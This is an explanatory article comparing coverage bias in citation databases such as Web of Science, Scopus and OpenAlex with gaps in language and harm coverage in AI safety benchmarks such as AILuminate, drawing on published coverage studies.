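# Coverage bias in citation databases and in AI safety evaluation suites

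## What do citation databases and AI evaluation suites measure?

A citation database catalogues research publications and records which ones cite which. Universities, funders and governments use counts from these databases to judge research. An AI evaluation suite is a collection of tests reported together, and companies and regulators use the results to judge how capable or safe an AI model is. Both are selective. Citation databases leave out most humanities journals and most work in languages other than English, and AI safety tests cover only a few of the world's languages.

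Coverage bias is the error a reader makes by taking the selected part for the whole. A field can look weak because a database omits its journals, and a danger can look absent because nobody tested for it. How large are the gaps in citation databases and AI safety evaluation suites, what causes them, and do they mislead people in the same way? To the extent that they do, what should the builders of evaluation suites test, and what should they publish about what they left untested?

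### What a citation database holds

A scholarly article normally ends with the works it cites. A citation database stores those citations along with the title, the authors, their institutions and the journal, so that a user can start from an old paper and find the later ones that cite it. Eugene Garfield created the first such database, the Science Citation Index, in 1963. It began with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations, according to Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, and it soon served a second purpose beside searching, which was to measure how much notice a publication had received. Five databases matter most today:

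- Web of Science grew out of Garfield's index, and the company Clarivate sells it by subscription. In-house editors choose the more than 22,000 journals in its main part, which Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* describes.
- Scopus is the rival that the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004. An outside board of researchers advises on what goes in, and Elsevier's *Content policy and selection* requires journals to have English titles and abstracts.
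- Google Scholar, also from 2004, is a free search engine for scholarly texts on the web. Google gives out no list of the sources in it, a weakness noted by Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*.
- Dimensions comes from the company Digital Science. Its makers want it to hold all the scholarly content they can get and leave the filtering to users, as Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, explain.
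- OpenAlex is a nonprofit database that opened in 2022, and anyone may download and reuse its data. OpenAlex (2026) put its size at 477 million works.

The gap between 22,000 selected journals and 477 million works of every sort comes largely from policy. Clarivate presents its selection as protection against fraudulent and predatory journals, which charge authors and skip proper review. Clarivate has a product to sell, but its argument has some merit because users of an inclusive database have to do the screening themselves. Narrow coverage is therefore a flaw only when people use the database to study research that its editors never meant to include or did not get round to adding.

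Studies of "Web of Science" coverage usually examine only the Core Collection, or some of the separate indexes inside it. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection Overview* lists coverage from 1900 for the science and social science indexes, from 1975 for the arts and humanities index and from 2005 for the book indexes. In late 2025 Clarivate added a collection of more than 32 million publications from outside the Core Collection to the same platform, according to KTU Library's *Research Commons* (2026), a notice to the library's users. A paper can therefore now be in Web of Science without being in the Core Collection.

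### From counts to indicators

The simplest indicator is output, the number of publications that a researcher, university or country has in the database. The other common indicators depend on citations. In an example from Waltman, five papers have 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations, for a total of 30 and an average of 6 per paper. A body of work has an h-index of h when h of its papers have at least h citations each and the remaining papers have no more than h. The h-index in this example is 3, because three papers have at least 3 citations each and the other two have no more than 3.

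Raw counts travel badly between fields, because biochemists cite one another far more than mathematicians do. Ten citations may be a fine result for a paper in mathematics and a poor one in biochemistry. Field-normalised impact corrects for this. The analyst divides each paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type, and then averages the results. In Waltman's example the expected numbers of citations are 21, 4, 2, 5 and 2, which gives

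(14/21 + 12/4 + 3/2 + 1/5 + 0/2) / 5 = 1.07

A score of 1 is average for the field, so these papers score slightly above average. Some analysts instead divide total citations by total expected citations, 30/34, which gives 0.88 and puts the same papers slightly below average. Waltman reports that most researchers seem to favour the first method, though the matter is not settled.

Both methods use only the records in the database. Suppose the paper with 12 citations appeared in a journal the database doesn't cover, and the field averages stay the same.

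| Indicator | All five papers in the database | Paper with 12 citations missing |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 4 |
| Total citations | 30 | 18 |
| Citations per paper | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| h-index | 3 | 2 |
| Field-normalised impact | 1.07 | 0.59 |

The author's score has dropped from just above average to well below it, although the work is the same. In real cases, citations from publications outside the database also go uncounted, and the field average covers only indexed papers, so an omission can raise or lower the score.

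Universities and ministries write such numbers into their rules. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. Their criteria include the number of publications, the number of citations and whether a recognised index lists the journal. Under the last criterion, the journal's inclusion in the database itself counts towards promotion.

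The two main university rankings built on citation data, the CWTS Leiden Ranking and the SCImago Institutions Rankings, use the share of a university's papers that are among the most cited 10% in their field. *Beyond genuine collaboration*, an article from 2026, describes how rankings push universities to apply similar measures to their own staff, because a university that declines risks falling behind. Analysts compare countries in the same way, adding up the papers whose authors work in each. Rankings and institutions now also have a choice of database. The Leiden Ranking has an Open Edition built on OpenAlex, and Borrego and Urbano report that the Sorbonne and the CNRS, France's national research organisation, have announced a move to OpenAlex as an alternative to the subscription databases.

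### What an AI evaluation suite holds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) divides a benchmark into a dataset, with the desired answers marked, and a metric that turns a model's answers into a score. A capability benchmark measures what a model can do. For example, MMLU tests general knowledge and HumanEval tests programming. A safety benchmark measures whether a model produces, assists or permits harm. An evaluation suite combines several benchmarks and other tests and reports their results together, often in the technical report that accompanies a new model.

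The makers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, for example, first agreed on a harm taxonomy, the list of harm categories from which writers produce the test items. The taxonomy has twelve categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation, hate and specialised advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Suppliers then wrote the prompts, 1,000 per category in the official test set. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safety filters and offers an excuse. Each prompt is a single request that gets a single answer, and version 1.0 was in English only.

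AILuminate's "specialised advice" category includes advice about elections, so a harmless item might ask when the polling stations in a certain town close. A model fails if it just states a time. It passes if it refuses or adds a warning that the information may be wrong. Whether the time is correct makes no difference. Someone who saw only the category's grade would hardly guess this, so it helps to read a benchmark's rules before its scores.

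People cannot mark all 12,000 answers, so most are marked by a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. AILuminate combines several judges, partly so that no developer's own judge can favour that developer's systems, and people check a small share of the results. Tests like this are usually summarised by the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything would be useless but would get a perfect score of zero, so some suites also measure over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a harmless request.

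A low-resource language has little digital text or few datasets, however many people speak it. An evaluation suite can test a model in such a language by translating English items or by using a native-authored test, which speakers of the language write in that language from scratch. Results from several languages can be summarized as an average or as a worst-case score, which is the lowest score among the languages tested. If a model answers safely 99, 98 and 70 percent of the time in three languages, its average is 89 percent and its worst-case score is 70 percent.

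None of these figures measures risk in the strict sense. Ghosh and colleagues follow the OECD's definitions, under which a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its consequences. They say they did not develop their taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. A good grade describes a model's answers, but how many people would be harmed also depends on who asks and what they do with the answer.

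Developers still use the scores to compare models, track progress and look for weaknesses, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes. They also publish them in technical reports and model cards (short public descriptions of a model), and *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compiled its list of common benchmarks from those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) likens a model to what economists call a credence good, whose quality the customer cannot check directly, so buyers rely on the score instead. Investors and journalists also follow the scores.

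Regulators cannot look inside a model and must rely on public results, incident reports and audits. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk, to evaluate them under standardised protocols. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), policy decisions increasingly rely on benchmark results for claims about capability, risk and readiness for deployment.

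### Coverage as a fraction

Coverage is the share of a stated whole that a database or test suite includes. The numerator is the number of things included. The denominator comes from a reference list, a fuller list that stands for the whole. Mongeon and Paul-Hus (2015), in *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus*, took theirs from Ulrich's, a worldwide directory of periodicals with about 63,000 active scholarly journals at the time:

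coverage = journals in the database / active scholarly journals in Ulrich's

Measured coverage depends a good deal on the reference list. Ulrich's lists periodicals but not books, so a discipline that publishes mainly in books could score 100 percent on this measure even if the database omitted most of its work. Counting journals also gives a quarterly that publishes twenty articles a year the same weight as a journal that publishes two thousand.

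AI evaluation suites can be measured against an even wider range of baselines than citation databases. MLCommons planned AILuminate in English, French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese. Version 1.0 covered one of these, which is a quarter of the plan but almost none of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak. Coverage of harms is harder to measure. AILuminate has prompts for all twelve categories in its own taxonomy, but its coverage would be just as complete if the taxonomy had six categories or thirty. Missing harms can be found only by comparing the taxonomy with a list that someone else drew up.

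### What a blank can mean

A zero, a low score or an empty cell may mean that somebody measured and found little, that they measured too little to tell, or that nobody measured.

If a historian with an h-index of 2 has written thirty articles, all in journals that the database indexes, and her colleagues publish in such journals too, the figure is a fair sign that other scholars seldom cite her. If the database has only two of the thirty, her h-index could not be higher than 2, however often those two were cited. If she instead writes only books in Hungarian for a publisher outside the database, a search for her name returns nothing, just as it would for someone who had never published. Real records also contain zeros caused by missing data. Borrego and Urbano describe a much-cited document on R, a programming language for statistics, that lists nine references but has none in its OpenAlex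 record.

When a model gives no harmful answers in some language, the strength of that evidence depends on how many harmful requests the test included. If it included 1,000, the evidence is strong, because a model with a true unsafe-response rate of 0.3 percent would give no harmful answers only about one time in twenty, assuming that the requests are a fair sample of what users would ask. If it included 20, the evidence is weak, because a model that fails one request in ten would still answer all 20 safely about one time in eight. If it included none, there is no result, and a reader who sees good scores in other languages may well assume that they apply to this one too.

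When a suite has too few requests in a language to give a strong result, adding more requests in that language would fix the problem. When it has none, someone first has to notice that the language is missing by checking the suite against a reference list of languages, because the suite itself doesn't show which ones it leaves out.

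## How much humanities and non-English research do citation databases leave out, and why?

In June 2014, Mongeon and Paul-Hus compared the journals in Web of Science and Scopus with those listed in Ulrich's. They downloaded 162,955 records from Ulrich's, which often had separate entries for a journal's print and online versions, and reduced them to 70,644 journals, of which 63,013 were active. They matched each database's journals to Ulrich's by ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical, and then by title, checking the title matches by hand. Web of Science covered 13,605 of the active journals (22 percent) and Scopus covered 20,346 (32 percent). The two sets overlapped heavily, so most of the world's scholarly journals were in neither database.

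### Differences between fields

Mongeon and Paul-Hus sorted the journals into four broad fields. In the table, "share" is the proportion of a list's journals that belong to a field, and the coverage columns give the proportion of Ulrich's journals that a database includes.

| Field | Journals in Ulrich's | Share of Ulrich's | Share of Web of Science | Share of Scopus | Web of Science coverage | Scopus coverage |
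|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences and engineering | 17,213 | 27.5% | 42.7% | 32.9% | 34% | 39% |
| Biomedical research | 13,232 | 21.2% | 27.4% | 30.6% | 28% | 47% |
| Social sciences | 22,519 | 36.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% | 13% | 25% |
| Arts and humanities | 9,559 | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 12% | 19% |

Arts and humanities journals made up 15.3 percent of Ulrich's but only 8.6 percent of Web of Science. Mongeon and Paul-Hus measure under-representation by dividing one share by the other and subtracting 1:

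8.6 / 15.3 − 1 = −0.44

The humanities' share of Web of Science was therefore 44 percent smaller than their share of Ulrich's. It would be easy to read this as meaning that the database left out 44 percent of humanities journals. In fact it left out 88 percent, since it had 1,172 of the 9,559:

1,172 / 9,559 = 0.12

The results differ because the first calculation compares coverage of the humanities with the database's average coverage, which was only 22 percent. A database with 5 percent of the journals in every field would show no under-representation by that measure. Scopus had 50 percent more humanities journals than Web of Science, but its under-representation figure was almost the same, at −43 percent, because it also had more journals in other fields. A ministry comparing historians with chemists needs the relative figure, while a historian who wants to know whether the database is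 likely to include her journal needs the absolute one.

Ulrich's also has errors. About 11,000 of the 34,274 titles on the Scopus list had no match in it. Some of those titles may have ceased publication, but others may be active journals that Ulrich's lacks. Of 363 Scopus journals that Ulrich's listed as inactive, 197 were still publishing. Mongeon and Paul-Hus corrected those entries but didn't check journals outside the two databases, so they probably undercounted unindexed journals and overstated coverage. Active Scopus journals missing from Ulrich's would have the opposite effect. These errors would have to differ greatly between fields to explain why Web of Science covered 34 percent of science and engineering journals but 12 percent of humanities journals.

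Mongeon and Paul-Hus's journal count dates from 2014. Web of Science has since grown to 22,704 journals, according to *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information* (Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, 2026). However, 9,504 of these are in the Emerging Sources Citation Index, which was added later and has easier entry rules. The remaining 13,200 are slightly fewer than the 2014 count.

Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado also counted the journal articles, reviews and letters from 2015 to 2024 in each database. In the social sciences and humanities, Web of Science has 2.1 million (29 percent of OpenAlex's 7.4 million) and Scopus has 3.2 million (44 percent). In biomedical and health sciences, the percentages are 82 for Web of Science and 80 for Scopus. These are rough comparisons of size that don't match individual papers. A third of OpenAlex's records also have no field label, and some of its contents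 would not pass any editor's review. Even so, the pattern is much the same as the one found using Ulrich's as the reference list for an earlier decade.

### Differences between languages

Visser and colleagues counted documents instead of journals. They found that 96 percent of Web of Science documents from 2008 to 2017 were in English, compared with 90 percent in Scopus and 86 percent in Dimensions. Their copy of Web of Science lacked the book index and the Emerging Sources index, which they presume has more work in other languages. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado found nearly the same shares for 2015 to 2024, with 96.2 percent in Web of Science and 90.8 percent in Scopus.

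Citation databases contain little non-English research partly because researchers write mostly in English. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) puts the English share of academic publishing worldwide at 80 to 95 percent, depending on the field, and rising. If the overall share were 95 percent, other languages would account for 5 percent of research, compared with 3.8 percent of Web of Science, a modest shortfall. If it were 80 percent, Web of Science would have only a fifth as much non-English work as expected for its size. Scopus would have about half as much as expected at 80 percent, and more than expected at 95 percent. The paper also notes that no comprehensive multilingual index exists, so any such estimate relies on incomplete lists. OpenAlex, the most inclusive of the large databases with language data, has 77.5 percent of its documents in English, but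 it too has gaps.

The databases also hold different non-English work. Visser and colleagues found that Web of Science held only 21 percent of Scopus's non-English documents, while Scopus held 57 percent of Web of Science's. The difference is clearest for Chinese in the newer figures, with 1.2 million documents from 2015 to 2024 in Scopus and about 88,000 in Web of Science. The choice of database therefore matters far more for studying Chinese-language research than the difference of a few percentage points in their English shares suggests.

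### Journals outside the commercial mainstream

Many small journals run on Open Journal Systems, a free program for managing and publishing journals that can send basic data about each one back to its makers. Khanna, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing*, used these data to find 25,671 journals that published at least five items in 2020. The journals came from 136 countries and published in 60 languages, about half of them mainly in English. Web of Science included 1.2 percent of them, even counting its Emerging Sources index. Scopus included 5.7 percent according to the paper's summary, but 7.2 percent (1,646 journals) according to its detailed table, which covers only journals with a usable ISSN.

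Indonesia's 45 percent share of these journals may lower the coverage figures, but it doesn't fully explain them. Even if none of the indexed journals in the sample were Indonesian, Web of Science would cover only 2 percent of the journals outside Indonesia, and Scopus about 12 percent.

Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri (2025), in *Geographical and disciplinary coverage of open access journals*, used a broader reference list called ROAD, a directory of free-to-read publications kept by the agency that assigns ISSNs. In May 2024 it had 62,701 active titles, about nine in ten of them journals. Web of Science had 6,157 of these titles (9.8 percent) and Scopus had 7,351 (11.7 percent). The rates are higher than for Open Journal Systems, probably because ROAD includes free-to-read journals from publishers of every size.

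Maddi and colleagues then divided each region's share of a database by its share of ROAD, so a score of 1 means proportional representation. By the same calculation, the humanities would score 0.56 in the 2014 comparison with Ulrich's. Oceania (here mostly Australia and New Zealand) scored 4.30 in Web of Science and 3.39 in Scopus. Europe and North America also scored above 1 in both databases, while Africa and Asia scored below 1.

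ROAD has its own distortions. France and Indonesia have the most titles in it. Many French laboratories run their own journals, and a 2019 Indonesian law requires universities to make research free to read, which encouraged them to start journals. Both countries could look under-represented in other databases partly because ROAD lists so many of their titles. ROAD also has gaps. Khanna and colleagues found that it listed fewer than half of the journals that run on Open Journal Systems. It has grown a good deal since then, but there may well be more free-to-read journals than it lists.

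### Citations as an entry requirement

Clarivate judges journals for Web of Science on 28 criteria. Twenty-four concern editorial quality, and four concern influence, which Clarivate judges mainly by citations. A journal that meets the quality criteria can enter the Emerging Sources index, but it must also meet the influence criteria to enter the science, social science or arts and humanities index. Treadway (2024), an executive editor at Clarivate, described entry to these three as competitive.

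Maddi and colleagues explain that the citations a journal needs to qualify must in effect come from journals already in the database. Suppose forty Portuguese-language literary studies journals cite one another frequently, but none is in Web of Science. The database would count almost no citations for any of them, so none would qualify. Admitting one would hardly raise its own count, because its citations come from the other thirty-nine. It would raise the others' counts slightly, since the database would then record the new member's citations to them. A field that starts outside the index therefore tends to stay outside unless the editors admit a group of its journals together.

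Khanna and colleagues offer limited evidence that citations cluster this way. They took one highly cited article in each of three languages from journals on Open Journal Systems and used Google Scholar to find citations to it. The English article, about statistical software, got 5 percent of its sampled citations from other journals on the platform. The share was 73 percent for an Indonesian article on teaching materials and 78 percent for a Portuguese translation of an essay by the philosopher Giorgio Agamben. Web of Science includes about 1 percent of the journals on the platform, so it would miss nearly all of those citations. Three articles are too few to establish how common the pattern is, but they show that a selective index can miss most of the citations to an article that has more than a thousand.

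Clarivate's editors can break the circle in which citations help a journal get indexed and indexing helps it get cited. Between 2006 and 2008, Web of Science deliberately added regional journals, and Maddi and colleagues name Australia as a large beneficiary. Leydesdorff, de Moya-Anegón and Guerrero-Bote (2009), in *Journal Maps on the Basis of Scopus Data*, report that the expansion added about 700 journals and noticeably improved coverage of Eastern Europe, with less effect elsewhere. The Emerging Sources index also weakens the circle because its entry rules don't consider citations, but studies and assessments that use only the three older indexes don't benefit from it.

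### Books and other kinds of writing

Web of Science and Scopus mainly index journals. This suits chemists and medical researchers, who report most of their results in articles. Mongeon and Paul-Hus note that scholars in the humanities and parts of the social sciences publish books more often, and that books matter more to their careers.

Scopus and Web of Science have both added books. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado report that Scopus now has about 399,000 stand-alone titles. Web of Science has a separate book index with 18 quality criteria. Its owner, Clarivate, accepts submissions only from publishers, so an author published by a small press depends on the press to apply. Visser and colleagues found that Dimensions had many more book chapters than Scopus, and that only a small share of the chapters in Dimensions were also in Scopus.

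Even within journals, measured coverage depends on what is counted. In 2014, Scopus had more humanities journals than Web of Science, with 1,781 against 1,172. Yet *Search where you will find most*, a 2022 comparison of 56 databases, estimates from how often certain words turn up in each database that Scopus has only roughly 47 percent as many arts and humanities records as Web of Science. A likely reason, noted by Visser and colleagues, is that Scopus leaves out book reviews. Web of Science includes them, along with reviews of films and plays and some poetry and fiction. Web of Science therefore covers the humanities better if book reviews count as scholarship, but Scopus may be better if only research articles count.

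### English abstracts and other formal requirements

Scopus accepts journals in any language, but it requires English abstracts, references in the Roman alphabet, an ISSN, a regular publication schedule and an online presence. A Spanish-language journal must therefore translate its abstracts, and an Arabic or Korean one must also convert its reference lists to the Roman alphabet. Some small journals don't meet the ISSN requirement. About 11 percent of those in the sample from Open Journal Systems had no ISSN that Khanna and colleagues could use to look them up.

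Web of Science also looks for English titles and abstracts. In 2007, the citation indexes that now belong to it included 17 of the more than 4,000 journals published in Chinese, according to Leydesdorff and colleagues. The indexes' owner at the time conceded that its selection system might be biased against journals in non-Latin alphabets.

The rule about English abstracts can't explain everything. Both databases ask for them, but Scopus has about fourteen times as many recent documents in Chinese as Web of Science. Its owners evidently found many Chinese journals that met the requirement or could be brought to meet it. The difference must come from other parts of the selection process, such as the competition for places in the main Web of Science indexes.

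### Where the publishers are

The United States and the United Kingdom published 55 percent of the Web of Science journals that Mongeon and Paul-Hus matched, and the Netherlands, home of Elsevier, published another 7 percent. These three countries were overrepresented in both databases and in all four fields, and most other countries were underrepresented. Five commercial publishers, most of them European, owned the journals that published more than half of all articles in Web of Science.

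Mongeon and Paul-Hus suggest that the favoured countries have a longer history of academic publishing and more money for it. The application process probably adds to their advantage. Only publishers can submit a journal to Clarivate, and a firm with two thousand journals can employ people who know what the editors want, while a university department with one journal has to learn the procedure from scratch.

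A publisher's country is a poor guide to where the research comes from, though. Authors in China wrote 13.7 percent of the Web of Science articles from 2013, but Chinese publishers had only 2 percent of the journals. Dutch authors wrote 2.3 percent of the articles, about a third of the Netherlands' share of journals. Chinese scientists got into the database by publishing in foreign journals, mostly in English. That route is less useful to a scholar of Chinese local history, whose readers are in China and whose subject may not interest a foreign editor.

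### The cost of selecting journals

Citation databases need people to read the journals they consider. According to Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*, each in-house editor covers particular subject categories, so as to know the journals there well. Clarivate also re-examines journals it has already accepted. Scopus gets about 3,500 applications a year. Of these, 34 percent meet the minimum requirements, and its board accepts about half of those, or roughly 600 journals. In 2014 Scopus lacked some 42,000 of the active journals in Ulrich's. At 600 a year, it would need about 70 years to add them all, even if they all qualified and no new journals were founded.

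Applying to a database also takes editors' time. *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (Simard, Basson and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of "diamond" journals, which charge neither authors nor readers. More than two-thirds of them had annual costs below $10,000, and more than half relied on volunteers. An unpaid editor may reasonably put the next issue before an application to Scopus.

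Clarivate's recent expansion suggests that selecting journals is expensive. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado point out that the 32 million publications it added in 2025 came from OpenAlex. To widen its coverage greatly, the company took in this existing collection and kept it separate from the Core Collection, whose journals its editors had chosen.

### How much of the gap does quality control explain?

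The databases' main argument for leaving journals out is that many aren't good enough to include. There is good evidence that an unselective database lets in bad material. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado describe a 2025 study that checked OpenAlex for 400 journals from Cabells Predatory Reports, a commercial list of suspect journals, and found 36.5 percent of them. OpenAlex also had more than 215,000 records from OMICS, a publisher that a US court ordered to pay $50 million after the Federal Trade Commission sued it over practices that included publishing articles with little or no peer review. Clarivate removes journals that fall below its standards. It expelled more than 50 in 2023, including titles from Springer, Elsevier and other large publishers, and another 17 in June 2024. These expulsions show that the checks have some effect, and that a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee quality.

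But predatory journals are far too few to account for the gap. Khanna and colleagues found 237 of their 25,671 journals in Cabells and 366 on a list that the librarian Jeffrey Beall kept until 2017. Since 82 journals were on both lists, 521 were under suspicion, or 2 percent, while Web of Science left out almost 99 percent of the 25,671. The researchers have a stake in the matter because they work with the organisation that makes Open Journal Systems, and such lists surely leave out some bad journals. Still, predatory journals could explain most of the omissions only if the lists left out dozens for each one they included.

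Clarivate could fairly reply that it asks for more than honesty, since an honest journal can still have weak peer review or come out two years late. Simard and colleagues provide a better test of this argument because they started from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which reviews a journal's practices before listing it. Among journals in the February 2024 edition that charge authors a fee, Web of Science or Scopus indexed 77 percent in biomedicine but only 30 percent in the social sciences and humanities. Among journals that charge no fee, they indexed 47 percent in biomedicine and 32 percent in the social sciences and humanities. Simard and colleagues treated the Emerging Sources index separately, so some of the apparently missing journals may be in it.

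Indonesia again accounts for part of the difference because it publishes more than a third of the fee-charging journals in the social sciences and humanities, almost none of which are in either database. Without Indonesia, coverage of that group would rise to about 45 percent, still far below the biomedical figure. The Directory's standards are probably lower than Clarivate's, and humanities journals might fail Clarivate's more often. Nobody has shown that they do, and selecting journals by citations would produce the same difference even if the journals were equally good.

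Another defence is that few people cite the missing work. Visser and colleagues found some support for this. Scopus had most of the documents with more than five citations in Dimensions or in Microsoft Academic, a free database with 73 million documents compared with Scopus's 27 million. But those larger databases lacked the reference lists of many publications, so they missed citations too.

Google Scholar searches a wider range of texts, and Khanna and colleagues used it to look up 8,548 websites that host journals on Open Journal Systems. The ten or so most-cited articles on the typical site had about 50 citations in total, but on 1,015 sites they had more than 500. Web of Science included only 279 of the journals in the whole sample, so at least 736 of those 1,015 sites had no journal in it.

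## How do judgements of fields and countries change when the database changes?

Adding papers to a database can make a country's research look worse, even when the added papers are as good as the ones already there. In an invented example, a country's researchers publish 100 papers in English and 50 in their own language, and every paper has 10 citations. The English papers' citations all come from journals in the database, but each local-language paper gets only 2 from those journals and the other 8 from local journals outside the database.

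| What the database includes | Papers | Citations counted | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| English papers only | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| English and local papers, but not the journals behind the 8 local citations | 150 | 1,100 | 7.3 |
| All papers and all citations | 150 | 1,500 | 10.0 |

The country has more papers and more citations in the second row than in the first, but its average is over a quarter lower. If a neighbouring country averages 9, the invented country is ahead in the first row and behind in the second. The first row has the right average even though it leaves out the local papers, which are a third of the country's work. The second row includes all the papers, but its average is too low because it counts only a fifth of the local papers' citations.

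The drop may be smaller in practice, because a database that takes in a local journal also takes in the citations from that journal. Suppose the database indexes half of the local journals, and the local citations are spread evenly among them. It would then hold 25 local papers with 6 counted citations each:

(100 × 10 + 25 × 6) / 125 = 9.2

The average would dip to 9.2 and return to 10 only when all the local journals were in.

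A low average can also be correct. If the local papers had only 2 citations each across all sources, because few people can read them, the average would be 7.3 however complete the database was. An analyst who sees 7.3 can't tell from the database alone whether it is missing citations or the papers have few readers.

### Germany and France

Around 2000, researchers at Leiden University in the Netherlands found this kind of drop in the Science Citation Index. In *Reply to Re*, a message to a mailing list for citation researchers, Van Leeuwen (2000) reported that when the group recalculated countries' scores without non-English papers, the scores of Germany, France and Switzerland changed drastically, which changed the country rankings. The effect appeared across all biomedical research in those three countries, and to a lesser extent in Italy, Spain and Japan. The group published the full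 study in 2001.

In the 2010 Leiden Ranking, which covered 500 universities, nearly all of the 69 German and French universities examined did better when only English papers counted. Universities with medical schools gained the most. German medical journals publish a lot of material for hospital doctors in Germany, who may use it without citing it in a paper.

Garfield, the founder of the index, was not impressed, and wrote in *Impact Factor in Germany and other non-English countries* (2000) that the complaint now seemed to be that the index covered too many German papers. He argued that including more non-English work makes a database better for finding literature but also lowers the average for the countries concerned. He added that the index also held many little-cited local journals in English, such as the *Texas Journal of Science*.

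Garfield's last point is a serious problem for the English-only correction. Suppose a second country publishes 100 papers with 10 citations each and 50 papers in minor regional journals with 2 each, all in English. Both countries average 7.3 citations per paper. Dropping the non-English papers raises the first country's average to 10 and leaves the second's at 7.3, although their records in the database differ only in language.

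Van Leeuwen accepted that low-impact English journals were an unsolved problem. He denied wanting to remove anything from the database, and said the group was concerned that people increasingly used a literature search tool to measure performance. An English-only average is a reasonable way to compare how much attention two countries' internationally oriented papers receive, but it leaves out papers written for a country's own doctors, so it is a poor measure of that country's medical research as a whole.

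### Missing citations or missing readers?

Garfield (1990), in *The Languages of Science Revisited*, reported that English papers typically made up 70 to 85 percent of the Science Citation Index and received three or four times as many citations as indexed articles in languages such as German. But the citation counts came from the index itself, so they would miss citations to German papers in German journals that it didn't cover.

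*Lost in translation*, a study of dentistry papers, offers a partial check because it used two sources of citations, Google Scholar and the database that became Web of Science. The researchers checked whether each paper had been cited at all, adjusting for the number of authors, the journal's impact factor (roughly, its average citations per article) and whether the topic was dental implants. The odds of being cited were 7 times as high for English papers as for German or French ones in Google Scholar, and 6 times as high in the other database. Sixfold odds mean that if half of the German and French papers had been cited, about 86 percent of comparable English papers would have been.

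The gap did not narrow in Google Scholar, which searches far more local material, as it should have if uncounted local citations were the main cause. This suggests that German and French dental papers really do have fewer readers who cite them. The test is limited because it treats a paper with one citation the same as a paper with fifty, Google Scholar also misses some local journals, and authors may save their best work for English journals. Still, a bigger database probably wouldn't have removed most of the disadvantage in dentistry.

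### Social sciences and humanities

In the social sciences and humanities, the worry was more about papers missing from the database than about poorly cited papers in it. Archambault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) studied the question because governments were considering extending citation-based evaluation to these fields, and critics had long argued that the indexes covered too little work in languages other than English. Their 2006 journal article was one of several studies to document an excess of English-language journals in the indexes. As in the first row of the table, leaving out papers lowers a field's measured output but need not change its average.

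Harzing and Alakangas measured how much the choice of database affects individual scholars by looking up 146 senior academics at the University of Melbourne in Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science. According to Harzing's (2016) summary of the results in *Do Google Scholar, Scopus and the Web of Science speak your language?*, Web of Science had on average 7 percent of the citations that Google Scholar had for humanities scholars, and 23 percent for social scientists. Scopus had 11 and 30 percent, respectively.

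Books are a more likely explanation for the 7 percent than language bias, because virtually everything these academics had published was in English. Some of the missing citations may be in Web of Science's data but not in its ordinary counts, because it has a separate search for citations to works outside its index. Harzing and Alakangas judged that search impractical for their purpose.

The humanities group was also small. Harzing and Alakangas left out a law professor who had published mainly in medical journals and had four times as many Web of Science citations as the other 19 members combined. They had good reason to exclude such an unusual case, but including it would have changed the result completely. The 7 percent is best read as a rough sign that the gap is very large.

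Google Scholar's higher counts include some noise. Its software gathers texts from the web with little human checking, so it can list the same work twice. It also counts citations from student theses and other documents that no journal has reviewed, though some of these citations are still evidence that somebody used the work. Noise can't plausibly account for the whole gap with Web of Science. About 86 percent of the humanities scholars' citations in Google Scholar would have to be spurious for Web of Science to have even half of their genuine citations.

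To measure the added effect of language, Harzing looked up two French, two German and two Brazilian professors of business or organisational sociology who published mainly in their own languages. In Google Scholar they had between 3,664 and 4,837 citations each, about the same as the average of 4,661 for full professors of social science at Melbourne. Web of Science had 0.31 percent of their citations and Scopus had 0.55 percent. Their average h-index was 26.3 in Google Scholar and 1.7 in each of the other two.

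Harzing chose six people with strong reputations at home and many publications, so they don't represent French, German or Brazilian academics in general. They also wrote more books and book chapters than the Melbourne professors, which makes it hard to separate the effect of language from that of format. But they do show how wrong a judgement of a person can be. A promotion committee using only Web of Science would conclude that hardly anyone had cited these six professors, while one using Google Scholar would find their citation records comparable to those of professors at a leading university.

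### Language labels in OpenAlex

OpenAlex seems to avoid these problems because it includes far more non-English work. It labels 75 percent of its articles from 2000 to 2020 as English, compared with more than 96 percent in Web of Science. Its share of German and French articles is four times that of Web of Science, its share of Japanese articles 31 times and its share of Korean articles 60 times.

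Many of OpenAlex's language labels are wrong. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) sampled 6,836 articles. They took up to 50 from each of the 55 languages that OpenAlex recognises, another 285 from each of the 11 most common ones, and another 1,000 labelled as English. Fourteen people looked for the full texts to check what language they were in. They couldn't find 986 of the articles and couldn't determine the language of another 103, which left 5,747.

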